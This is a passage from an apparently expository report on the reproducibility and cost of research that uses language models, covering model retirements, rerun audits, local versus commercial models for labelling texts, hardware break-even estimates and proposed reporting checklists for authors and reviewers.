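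Even copying can be unreliable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open-weight models, all hosted by one company, to list the rules in a prompt. Most of the rules were already marked, so the models mainly had to copy them. Sarkar repeated each request two to five times and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

J = items in both lists / items in either list.

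If two lists of five items share four, they contain six different items in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. The models' average J ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent to 0.96 for the most consistent. Every run produced the same items in only 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt.

As with agents, researchers can deal with this by repeating the experiment and reporting the range of results. Generating the political scientists' 50,000 labels ten times would cost $275 with Claude Haiku 4.5 or $2,200 with Claude Fable 5.2.

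### Five studies that could still run

In 2025, a group of software engineering researchers tried to find out how many published studies survive all four problems. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers with LLM experiments from two leading conferences held in 2024. Of these, 78 came from ICSE and seven from ASE. The numbers then fell quickly:

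- 69 of the 85 papers used OpenAI's models;
- 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, so the team tried to rerun them;
- five of the 18 could run; and
- none of the five gave fully matching results, though two matched in part.

Some later papers misreport this result as none of 85. Angermeir and colleagues did not try to rerun the other 67, and they deliberately left out the 16 papers that did not use OpenAI models.

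They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They used the repeated runs to estimate the range that should contain 95% of results, and counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within that range.

| Task in the original study | Runs | Approximate cost | Original figures within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| translating code into other programming languages | 15 | $450 | none |
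| summarising code | 30 | $30 | none |
| writing search patterns for text | 30 | $30 | 5 of 26 |
| finding security flaws | 30 | $36 | about two-thirds |
| sorting entries in software logs | 30 | $40 | 25 of 32 |

The log study was reproduced more closely than "partly reproduced" might suggest. Seven of its 32 figures fell outside the 95% range, but most were close, and one or two would probably have fallen outside by chance. The security study's partial success is less impressive because its results varied so much that a new result could easily fall within their range. The share of reported flaws that were real, for example, ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs.

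The biggest failure was in translating code. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but only 45.6% to 55.3% worked in the reruns. The paper named its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version, gpt-4-0613. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either step could explain some of the difference, so the reruns don't prove that the original figure was wrong.

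The code summarising study had mostly used code-davinci-002, a Codex model. Angermeir and colleagues could rerun only the part that used GPT-3.5, and they again had to choose which version to use.

### What the authors left out and what OpenAI withdrew

Most of the failures were the authors' responsibility. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had packages too incomplete to repair. Eight did not name the model. Only 29 gave the temperature, while 50 reported their prompts in full or as templates.

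Retired models affected five of the 18 studies, but two of those five could still partly run. Of the 13 studies that could not run, ten had no retired model among their listed problems. Their problems were missing scripts, software that no longer worked together, poor instructions or programming errors. For one study, the only problems listed were a retired model and a retired outside service, so its authors could have done little about them.

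*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in code, software requirements and version details across 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, with modest improvements in recent years. Both studies also found that the badges conferences award for good research materials are unreliable. In the study by Angermeir and colleagues, about half of the packages with a "reusable" badge no longer met the requirements a year later.

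These proportions are from 2025, and the share of the problem caused by the provider has grown since. At least four of the five reruns used gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and OpenAI scheduled both to shut down on October 23, 2026. Angermeir and colleagues published everything needed to repeat their work, but documentation cannot replace a model that has been shut down. Shutdowns now affect authors regardless of how careful they were, as the audit of 74,029 papers also suggests.

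OpenAI says it does not change a dated version of a model in ways that affect its output. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this, but too few of the papers named the exact version they used.

### Who can check a result before the model closes

All the runs in the table cost about $586, which many laboratories in rich countries could easily afford. In a country at the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group, that is about half the yearly national income per person. The sum did not cover full reruns. Angermeir and colleagues tested translation from only two programming languages on one dataset, because each repeat cost about $30. Another of the 18 papers reported that a single run cost up to $600.

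Free access can hide these costs from the original team. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) discloses that its authors used Codex for free through a private API, and warns that generating so many programs could otherwise cost thousands of dollars, which might prevent others from reproducing the work.

While a model is running, a well-funded team can check results that a poorer team can't. After the shutdown, neither team can check them, but the richer team has already had the chance to check the papers it cares about, while the poorer team may still have been waiting for a grant.

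That chance can be short. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two GPT-4o snapshots three months later. OpenAI reviews applications for research credits only once a quarter, so a team that applied after the announcement might get its credits too late to use GPT-4o.

Losing access to a model is also harder for researchers with little money. A large laboratory can repeat its whole experiment on a newer model, while a doctoral student who has already paid participants may have to publish with the data collected so far. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* calls sudden loss of access an equity concern and recommends open models, but acknowledges that these models need powerful hardware.

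### Notice periods and preserved weights

OpenAI now promises much more warning than it gave Codex users. Its minimum periods are:

- six months for generally available models;
- three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding; and
- as little as two weeks for previews.

The three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seems to fall short of the six months that generally available models should get. OpenAI may act faster for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements doesn't include a reason. In October, a user on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

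Some versions have lasted much longer than critics feared. In March 2023, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* warned that OpenAI maintained snapshots for only three months. The GPT-4 snapshot of March 14, 2023 stayed available until March 26, 2026. Three years is enough for most papers to get through peer review, but researchers who doubt a result after that can't rerun the study on the same snapshot.

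On Azure, Microsoft schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch and limits the model to existing customers after 12 months. OpenAI has also closed old versions to new users before shutting them down, as it did with a GPT-3.5 snapshot in June 2024. This suits businesses that need time to move their products to another model, but it makes studies harder to reproduce because the team repeating the work is often a new customer.

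In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, but says the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring back a retired model, but it does not give researchers a right to use it, and nobody outside the company can check a result against weights in storage. The promise would be more useful if Anthropic also committed to something like reopening each retired model for a few weeks a year, so that researchers could submit their reruns together.

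Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic intends to approve these requests liberally. The company chose Opus 3 partly because researchers and users found its character unusually interesting. It has not committed to doing the same for other models, so a team that used a less popular Claude model for routine labelling can't count on keeping access to it.

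### What saved outputs can restore

Researchers can protect part of their work by keeping every answer the model gave. For *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), the team saved its prompts and outputs with digital fingerprints that reveal any later alteration. Other researchers can recalculate the published tables without an internet connection or an API account. The team treats any new request to the model as a new replication attempt, because the provider may have changed something since.

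Saved outputs can also help researchers find mistakes. Sarkar kept 293 of them and later rechecked the study's analysis. One setting was described as a percentage but worked as a fixed amount. Correcting it raised the number of cases in which the results settled before the final run from 50 to 80 out of 98. Sarkar also compared the lists with the marked rules to examine a new question, whether consistent models were accurate, without making any new requests.

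By then, a rerun in the original form was no longer possible. Sarkar had finished collecting data on June 11, 2026, and on July 15 the hosting company withdrew four of the eight models. Because these were open-weight models, another team could look for the weights elsewhere and run them, but it couldn't be certain that they were exactly the files the company had served.

Sarkar could not determine from the saved data why a DeepSeek model had failed in all 27 logged attempts. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that the model was inaccessible, but Sarkar now suspects that the study's own program timed out after 60 seconds, before the model had finished reasoning. Running the model again with more time could test this, but the company has withdrawn it.

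The political scientists' archive would have the same limits. A second team could compare the 50,000 saved labels with its own reading of the posts, correct a faulty calculation or find out whether the model did worse on sarcasm. It could do this without paying a provider, so a public archive is especially valuable to a team with no API budget. But the team could not use the archive to find out how the model would have labelled the posts under a clearer definition of "oppose", or to label next year's posts.

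*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), a study of 1,500 attempts to have models reorganise code, lists the model names, prompts, settings and files for each condition. Others can use these records to set up the same experiment, but according to the study, the models may not produce the same code again.

After a model is shut down, anyone who did not save its outputs has to rely on copies that others saved. On October 14, 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had been shut down two years earlier. By mid-November, nobody had replied.

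## Classifying conflict events: a local model against commercial ones

No company can shut down a model that researchers keep on their own computers, but the model has to be good enough for the work. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested whether such a model is good enough to classify descriptions of terrorist attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. The database covers more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020 and assigns each one or more of nine attack types.

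Meher took ModernBERT, a small text model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 whose attack types were already known. This took about four hours on one A100 GPU and cost $5 to $15. Meher named the result Confli-mBERT and compared it with ConfliBERT, an existing model trained on writing about conflict.

Both models then classified 2,000 later incidents, as did several language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran through paid APIs, although DeepSeek's weights are public. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 ran on consumer hardware.

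The table gives the F1 score for each attack type:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For kidnappings, precision is the share of the model's "kidnapping" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real kidnappings that the model finds.

| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
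| bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| attack on a facility | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
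| unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| hostages in a barricade | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| incidents with every type correct | 79.7% | 75.8% | 65.9% | 61.0% | 56.5% | 51.9% |

Confli-mBERT classified incidents with an accuracy about ten percentage points higher than Gemini, the best of the API models. But Gemini did better on hijackings, unarmed assaults and barricades, which are rare, so Confli-mBERT was trained on few examples of them. The sample contained only eight hijackings and twelve barricade incidents, so the scores for those two categories are very uncertain.

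If all nine types count equally, Gemini's average F1 is 0.60 and Confli-mBERT's is 0.58. Gemini does worst on "unknown", a category whose meaning depends on how the database's coders used it. Without that category, Gemini's average rises to 0.67 and Confli-mBERT's stays at 0.58. Researchers could safely use Confli-mBERT to count bombings per year, but would do better with Gemini or ConfliBERT to study hijackings.

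The test shows the value of labelled examples more than any advantage of local models over commercial ones. Confli-mBERT was trained on 170,623 incidents. Meher calls the language models' test zero-shot (without examples), but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains five examples. The local models without fine-tuning did worst, with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 classifying only 31% of incidents correctly.

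Confli-mBERT was much faster than the API models. It classified 37,709 incidents in 5.5 minutes on a MacBook, or nearly 6,900 a minute. Sending 2,000 incidents to each of five API models (two more than appear in the results) took about 77 minutes, or 130 answers a minute across all five.

The API fees were small. Classifying the 37,709 incidents once would have cost $3.77 with DeepSeek, $9.99 with Gemini and $18.85 with Claude Haiku. Meher estimates that a real project costs 5 to 20 times as much as a single pass, because researchers keep revising their prompts.

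Meher could fine-tune a model for $15 because the database already supplied the labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a crowdworker's judgement of which of two answers is better costs about $1.30. If a label cost the same, labelling 2,000 posts would cost the political scientists $2,600, almost 12 times as much as labelling all 50,000 with Claude Fable 5.2.

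*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 disciplines, reports that small specialised models often outperform large general ones in other sciences too. But it found no specialised reasoning models for sociology, history or social anthropology, so researchers in those fields may have to train their own.

### Newer open models on a laptop

Recent open-weight models do much better without fine-tuning than the ones Meher ran locally. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig 2026) tests five of them, with 14 to 31 billion parameters, on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. It compares them with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 34 political science classification tasks, most with 500 texts.

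Claude Sonnet had the highest average F1 (0.668), and the best local model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.648. When Hilbig picked the best model of each kind for each task, the API models led by an average of only 0.015, and the local models matched or beat them on nine tasks. A team can't know in advance which model will do best, so Hilbig recommends testing several on 100 to 300 hand-labelled texts.

The API models' lead averaged 0.004 on tasks with two categories and 0.025 on tasks with many categories or several labels per text. The political scientists have three categories, so they would probably lose little by using a local model.

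Researchers would have to be careful about putting several posts into one prompt. Hilbig found that putting ten texts in each prompt usually saved time with little loss of accuracy, but on one task it led Gemma 4 26B to give unusable answers for 72% of the texts. GPT-5.5 had a similar problem on another task, so paying for an API does not prevent it.

### Scoring essays

In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) asked whether cheaper open models are also less fair. They had language models score essays by school pupils and learners of English, then compared the scores with those of human experts. In the main test, each prompt included three essays that experts had already scored.

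| Model | Agreement with experts | Correlation with experts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.964 | 0.553 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4o | 0.960 | 0.580 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.970 | 0.548 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.955 | 0.560 | 0.045 |

The agreement measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The open models did about as well as OpenAI's. But the correlations of around 0.55 suggest that none of the models ranked individual essays very accurately, so the high agreement figures may overstate their accuracy.

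To test fairness, Oketch and colleagues calculated the error for each essay as the expert's score minus the model's. They then compared errors between writers aged 25 or under and older writers, and between Asian writers and everyone else. The differences were mostly small, though some models showed gaps of up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar patterns. These two comparisons are reassuring, but grouping all non-Asian writers together could obscure differences among them.

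According to the paper's abstract, Llama 3 is up to 37 times as cost-efficient as GPT-4, while the appendix lists the leading open models as 15 to 17 times cheaper. Both figures use GPT-4, the most expensive model in the test, as the baseline. The open models' cost advantage is smaller against GPT-4o, which cost less than GPT-4 and scored about as well. Oketch and colleagues paid hosting companies to run all the open models except OLMo 2, so the savings did not come from using their own hardware.

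### Training data from an open model

In one test, an open-weight model also produced better training data than a proprietary one. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, wanted to train a programming agent without paying people to write examples. They used GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in four steps:

1. GLM receives a vague instruction and a randomly chosen function from a real program, and changes the code.
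2. It writes a description of the change.
3. It starts again from the original code and tries to make the same change from the description alone.
4. A program calculates what share of the lines changed in the first attempt also appear in the second.

Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen 3-32B on 4,933 records of GLM's work, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved from 24.4% to 38.5%. Training it instead on 4,776 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work, made in the same way, raised the share to 30.0%.

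Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to GLM being the stronger model. They add that training data is more useful when it includes the full reasoning, which commercial providers often hide. A newer Claude model might have done better than GLM. A model trained on data from Claude 4 Sonnet scored 48.5%, but in that test it could read twice as much text at once, so the scores are not comparable.

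A team that uses GLM also avoids the ban on developing competing models that troubled the Alpaca group, but it still has to follow the open model's licence.

Two other studies support using open models for this purpose. Banerjee and colleagues made training examples with open-weight models for one to two cents each, about what Alpaca's examples had cost. They chose open models partly so that the model version would stay fixed during the study and others could repeat the work without paying for an API. *Human or Synthetic?* compared this data with human judgements, not with a proprietary model's output. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) replaced a proprietary generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B, and the full version of its method still gave the best results.

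### Three months behind, or six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

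Open models' lag behind commercial ones grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical lag at about four months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top proprietary models from six to seven months earlier. Barry identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

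A three-month lag hardly matters for labelling posts, because a model that runs on a laptop can already do this well. But when a study is about a proprietary model, an open-weight model cannot replace it, however close their scores are.

The open-weight models that come closest to the proprietary ones can also be far too large for a laptop. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* that Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi family, needed 16 A100 GPUs costing $240,000. This cost helps explain why few institutions use the largest open-weight models.

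### When running a model locally is cheaper

Buying hardware pays off once a team has avoided enough API fees to cover the purchase. If *H* is the price of the hardware, *a* the API fee for one post and *e* the cost of the electricity to label it locally, the break-even number of posts is

*n* = *H* / (*a* − *e*).

Pan and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate how many months a business would need to recover the cost of its hardware. A 32-billion-parameter model on a $2,000 graphics card would pay for itself in 2.3 months compared with GPT-5, while Kimi K2 would take 69 months. They assumed the hardware was busy throughout the working week and nobody had to be paid to maintain it.

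Pan and colleagues also assumed that the model writes two tokens for each one it reads. In the political scientists' labelling job, it reads 50 tokens for each one it writes. Since APIs charge more for output, labelling through an API costs much less per token than Pan and colleagues assumed, and the hardware takes longer to pay for itself.

For a rough estimate, assume that the political scientists use Gemma 4 26B and that labelling 50,000 posts takes 12 hours, about as long as Hilbig's laptop would need. The graphics card costs $2,000, its 2025 price, and uses 575 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100, a more powerful data-centre processor, rents for $2 an hour, the rate Shen and colleagues used.

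| Route | 50,000 posts | 5 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $220 | $22,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $27.50 | $2,750 |
| open-weight model run by a host | $2–$25 | $200–$2,500 |
| rented H100 | $24 | $2,400 |
| new graphics card | $2,001 | $2,100 |
| suitable laptop that the team already owns | about $1 or less | about $100 or less |

The hosting prices come from Ibrahim and Zaki's measurements. The card becomes cheaper than Fable after about 460,000 posts and cheaper than Haiku after about 3.8 million. It would become cheaper than a host that charges $2 for 50,000 posts after about 100 million.

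Renting an H100 is cheaper than using Haiku if the job takes less than 14 hours. An H100 should be much faster than a laptop, so the rental figures are probably too high. But the table leaves out staff time. If a research assistant needs a day to set up the local model, that day's wages will probably exceed the whole Haiku bill for 50,000 posts.

A team that already owns a suitable laptop saves money from the first post, if it can wait for the results. Five million posts would take 50 days. A small fine-tuned classifier as fast as Confli-mBERT would take about 12 hours, so for very large jobs it may be worth paying for the labelled examples needed to train one.

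The break-even point rises in proportion to the price of the hardware. If the graphics card cost 25% more, the team would have to label about 4.7 million posts, instead of 3.8 million, to break even with Haiku.

### Paying a host

For most small jobs, the cheapest option for a team without its own hardware is to pay a company to run an open-weight model. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* describes a study of the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed ones, yet closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the study, explained that switching can be expensive for organisations that have built their systems around a closed model.

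Paying a host to run a model can also be cheaper than running it oneself. Shen and colleagues calculated that each training example cost 18.7 cents when they ran GLM on rented processors and 9.2 cents through Z.ai's API, which charged less for repeated text.

Hosting is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

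A hosted open-weight model shares some disadvantages with a proprietary one. The host sees the data and can change the version or withdraw the model, as happened to Sarkar. But if a host stops serving a model, researchers can look for another host or download the weights. A team could use a host for the main job and keep a copy of the weights in case a reviewer asks for more runs.

### What a local copy secures

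A local copy gives a team a fixed version that no provider can withdraw. It also keeps the texts private, because they never leave the team's machine. Meher points out that descriptions of attacks contain sensitive information about victims and perpetrators, and that sending them to a foreign company may break a university's rules, a data agreement or European privacy law.

The team still needs suitable hardware and someone who can install the model, check its answers and keep the software working. It also usually can't find out what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

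A model's training data may have included the test used to evaluate it. Hilbig took several tasks from public datasets and could not rule out that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Proprietary models may have the same problem.

Some models do come with their training data, including OLMo 2, which Oketch and colleagues tested. Without example essays, its agreement with the experts was 0.77, compared with about 0.92 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But OLMo 2 was less than a fifth of their size, so the result does not show that publishing the data makes a model worse.

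### Dependence on Chinese models

Researchers who want the most capable open-weight model currently have to choose a Chinese one. By Raschka's measure, the best American alternative is about three months further behind. They have more choice for ordinary labelling, since Hilbig's best local model came from Google and another came from the French company Mistral.

Which models researchers can use also depends on governments. Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated banning Chinese models and decided against it. If it ever did ban them, a university might have to stop using Qwen even though it has the weights on its own server. Eastwood reports that Nagle thinks the United States may benefit from investing in its own leading models to compete with China. If those models were open, researchers would have more choice.

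Access to future open-weight models is at greater risk than access to current ones. If China stopped its companies from publishing new weights, researchers could keep using the version they had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind the proprietary models every month. That would hardly affect the political scientists, whose labels don't require the newest model, but it would be a serious problem for a laboratory that studies how the most capable AI models work internally, because it needs the weights and cannot get them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

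## Proposed rules for authors and reviewers, and whether unequal access is unfair

Since open-weight models can often label texts about as well as commercial ones, journals and conferences could ask authors why they chose a commercial model. Researchers have proposed such rules since 2023. None of the main proposals would ban proprietary models, but they would mostly require authors to explain their choices more fully and limit what reviewers can demand.

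### From Rogers's rule to open models first

A baseline is an existing system that authors compare their method with. In 2023, Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, argued that closed models such as GPT-4 should not become a "universal baseline" the way BERT once was. Her rule, as Willison quotes it in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, is that whatever "is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline". Under this rule, reviewers could not require a comparison with GPT-4, though authors could still choose to include one.

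Rogers also argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". This goes too far, because a single recorded answer can prove that a system is able to do something harmful. The rule is sound without that claim, because a comparison that nobody can repeat later may be worth making but should not be required of everyone.

Palmer, Smith and Spirling instead put the burden on authors in their 2024 article, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling had already warned that companies might change their training data and business models at any time, and wanted researchers to build open models together. One example was BLOOM, which Hugging Face built with more than 1,000 volunteers and some French government money. Companies such as Alibaba and Google have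 since released much better open-weight models, but most don't meet Spirling's standard because nobody outside the companies knows which documents the models were trained on.

A duty to justify needs criteria, or authors will write that GPT performed best and move on. Michaelov and colleagues offer some, based on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Aim | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
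|---|---|---|
| proving that a model can do something | sufficient | sufficient |
| generating solutions that someone can verify | sufficient | sufficient |
| measuring how a model behaves | only if its version stays fixed | sufficient |
| comparing models | only if outsiders can also separate the model from the rest of the product | sufficient |
| explaining behaviour from a model's internal states | not sufficient | sometimes sufficient |

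A proprietary model would be suitable for measurement only if its owner let users choose an exact version, kept that version available for a reasonable time and gave some assurance of both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all this, though OpenAI's dated snapshots partly meet these conditions.

The political scientists' labels fall between two rows of the table. The team can check a sample of them by hand, which makes the choice of model less important, but it cannot check all 50,000.

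McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*. They want psychology researchers to report their use of models in a standard way and to give priority to open models, which would make proprietary models the exception.

### How 80 experts voted

On June 9, 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published a standard way of reporting, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, has 14 items. Spirling, McLoughlin and one of McLoughlin's co-authors were on the ten-person team that drafted it.

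The team started with 29 possible items. In the first round, 68 experts rated and commented on them, and the team cut the list to 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted on each remaining item, which needed more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 54) to be included.

| Should authors report this? | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| exact model, version and date of access | 80 |
| exact prompts | 79 |
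| funding and free access from companies | 58 |
| transcripts of conversations with the model | 53 |
| computing resources and cost | 44 |
| reasons for choosing the model | 43 |
| comparison with other models or methods | 39 |

The idea that Palmer and colleagues had proposed two years earlier won a majority but fell 11 votes short of the threshold, and the item on transcripts fell one vote short. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept the rejected items as optional. Several experts said informally that they still considered some of these items important but had voted only for items that apply to almost every study.

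Of the 80 experts, 68 worked in North America or Europe and none in Africa. A panel with more members from poorly funded laboratories might have voted differently on cost. It's hard to guess how, because reporting costs could protect such laboratories from expensive demands or draw attention to how little they can spend.

The checklist's template, *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), accepts cost and ease of use as reasons for choosing a model, such as one a university already provides, if these benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The required item on funding covers free access to models, so a laboratory given a free ChatGPT or Claude plan would have to disclose the gift even if it believed the gift had not influenced the study.

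### What journals and conferences have adopted

Rogers's idea has had the most success. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main natural language processing conferences, now tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is "only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim the authors are making". Its reasons are that the test questions may have been in the model's training data and that outsiders know too little about the model for the comparison to mean much.

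Under the same guidelines, authors should explain why they chose their models. This is a mild form of what Palmer and colleagues wanted, but it applies equally to open models.

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other journal or conference with a policy on studying closed models. One sentence in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) does encourage authors who need language models for their research to use "ethically-sourced and open models". But the sentence appears among rules on using AI to write papers, and the policy sets no penalty for ignoring it.

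Feuerriegel and colleagues offer GUIDE-LLM to editors and reviewers, but they name no journal that requires it.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist of 12 items. Four of them apply only to models that authors reach through a provider:

- the access route, including the provider, the interface, and any memory, web search or tools;
- the retirement status, with the shutdown date if the provider has announced one;
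- a plan for after retirement, which can be saved outputs, a named open-weight substitute with its own results, or a statement that nobody will be able to repeat the study exactly; and
- the use and cost, such as the number of requests, the tokens and the approximate bill.

They compared the items with GUIDE-LLM and with the checklists of ACL and two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI:

| Item | GUIDE-LLM | ACL | NeurIPS | AAAI |
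|---|---|---|---|---|
| access route | yes | partly | partly | no |
| retirement status | no | no | no | no |
| plan for after retirement | no | no | no | no |
| use and cost | optional | partly | partly | no |

The two missing items are the ones about shutdowns. If ACL added them, readers would see the answers, because ACL publishes completed checklists. The checklist for a survey of peer review by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), for example, shows a yes, a no or "not applicable" for each question and lists where in the paper to find the details. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also been able to reject a paper without review for serious checklist violations, such as answering yes to every question regardless of whether it applies.

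Dong and colleagues also want ACL to number the versions of its checklist and revise it regularly, as medical journals do with their reporting guidelines.

### A poor disclosure and a good one

Suppose the political scientists label their 50,000 posts with GPT-4o in November 2026, three times over, and check the results against 1,000 posts that they have labelled by hand. They could report this badly or well:

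| Item | Poor disclosure | Good disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| access route | "We used ChatGPT." | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through OpenAI's own API, November 9 to 11, 2026; separate requests without memory, web search or tools |
| retirement status | nothing | still in service on November 12; OpenAI's list of retirements gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date |
| plan for after retirement | "Data are available on request." | all 150,000 labels and the prompts are public; on the hand-labelled posts, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.68; exact reruns will be impossible after the shutdown |
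| use and cost | "Costs were low." | 150,000 requests, 75 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens; about $203, from a university grant |

The two scores are invented. The bill assumes prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Readers of the poor version can't tell which model produced the labels, or whether the team used the chat application, the API or an unofficial reseller. The good version includes this information in about 80 words. It also shows that anyone who doubts the result has two months to rerun it. If the paper comes out in March, those two months will have passed, but a second team could still label the posts with Gemma and would know roughly how much accuracy to expect.

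Authors can satisfy the third item by admitting that nobody will be able to repeat the study, without preserving anything. This admission is useful to readers, but a journal that wants results to last should also require the saved outputs wherever privacy and copyright allow.

For a model that runs on authors' own machines, Dong and colleagues replace the four items with questions about hardware, software and the exact files. They completed this version for their own audit, which used about 90 hours of graphics processor time.

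### The reviewer who wants the newest model

If a reviewer asked the political scientists to repeat the labelling with Claude Fable 5.2, one pass would cost $220, more than the rest of the study. A similar request for a paper about agents could cost thousands of dollars.

Under the ACL rule, whether a reviewer can reasonably ask for a test on Fable depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that support for the immigration law fell after a speech, readers need to know whether the labels are accurate. They can judge that from the hand-labelled posts, and Fable is irrelevant. If the paper claims that no language model can recognise sarcasm, the reviewer is right to ask about the best one. The team can then pay for the test or limit the claim to the models it tried, which costs nothing. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also object when a paper tests models of a certain size and draws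 conclusions about language models in general.

Dong and colleagues would require the reviewer to show that the more expensive model is "necessary to evaluate the claim rather than merely preferable". Otherwise, the reviewer should suggest improvements the authors can make with the resources they have. Similarly, ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to list extra experiments of any kind as suggestions unless the claim depends on them. It also tells reviewers not to penalize a paper for falling short of the best published results unless the authors claimed otherwise.

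If a review breaks these rules, authors can report it to the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. But the chair decides whether the complaint is justified, and many authors may not want to argue with someone who is judging their paper.

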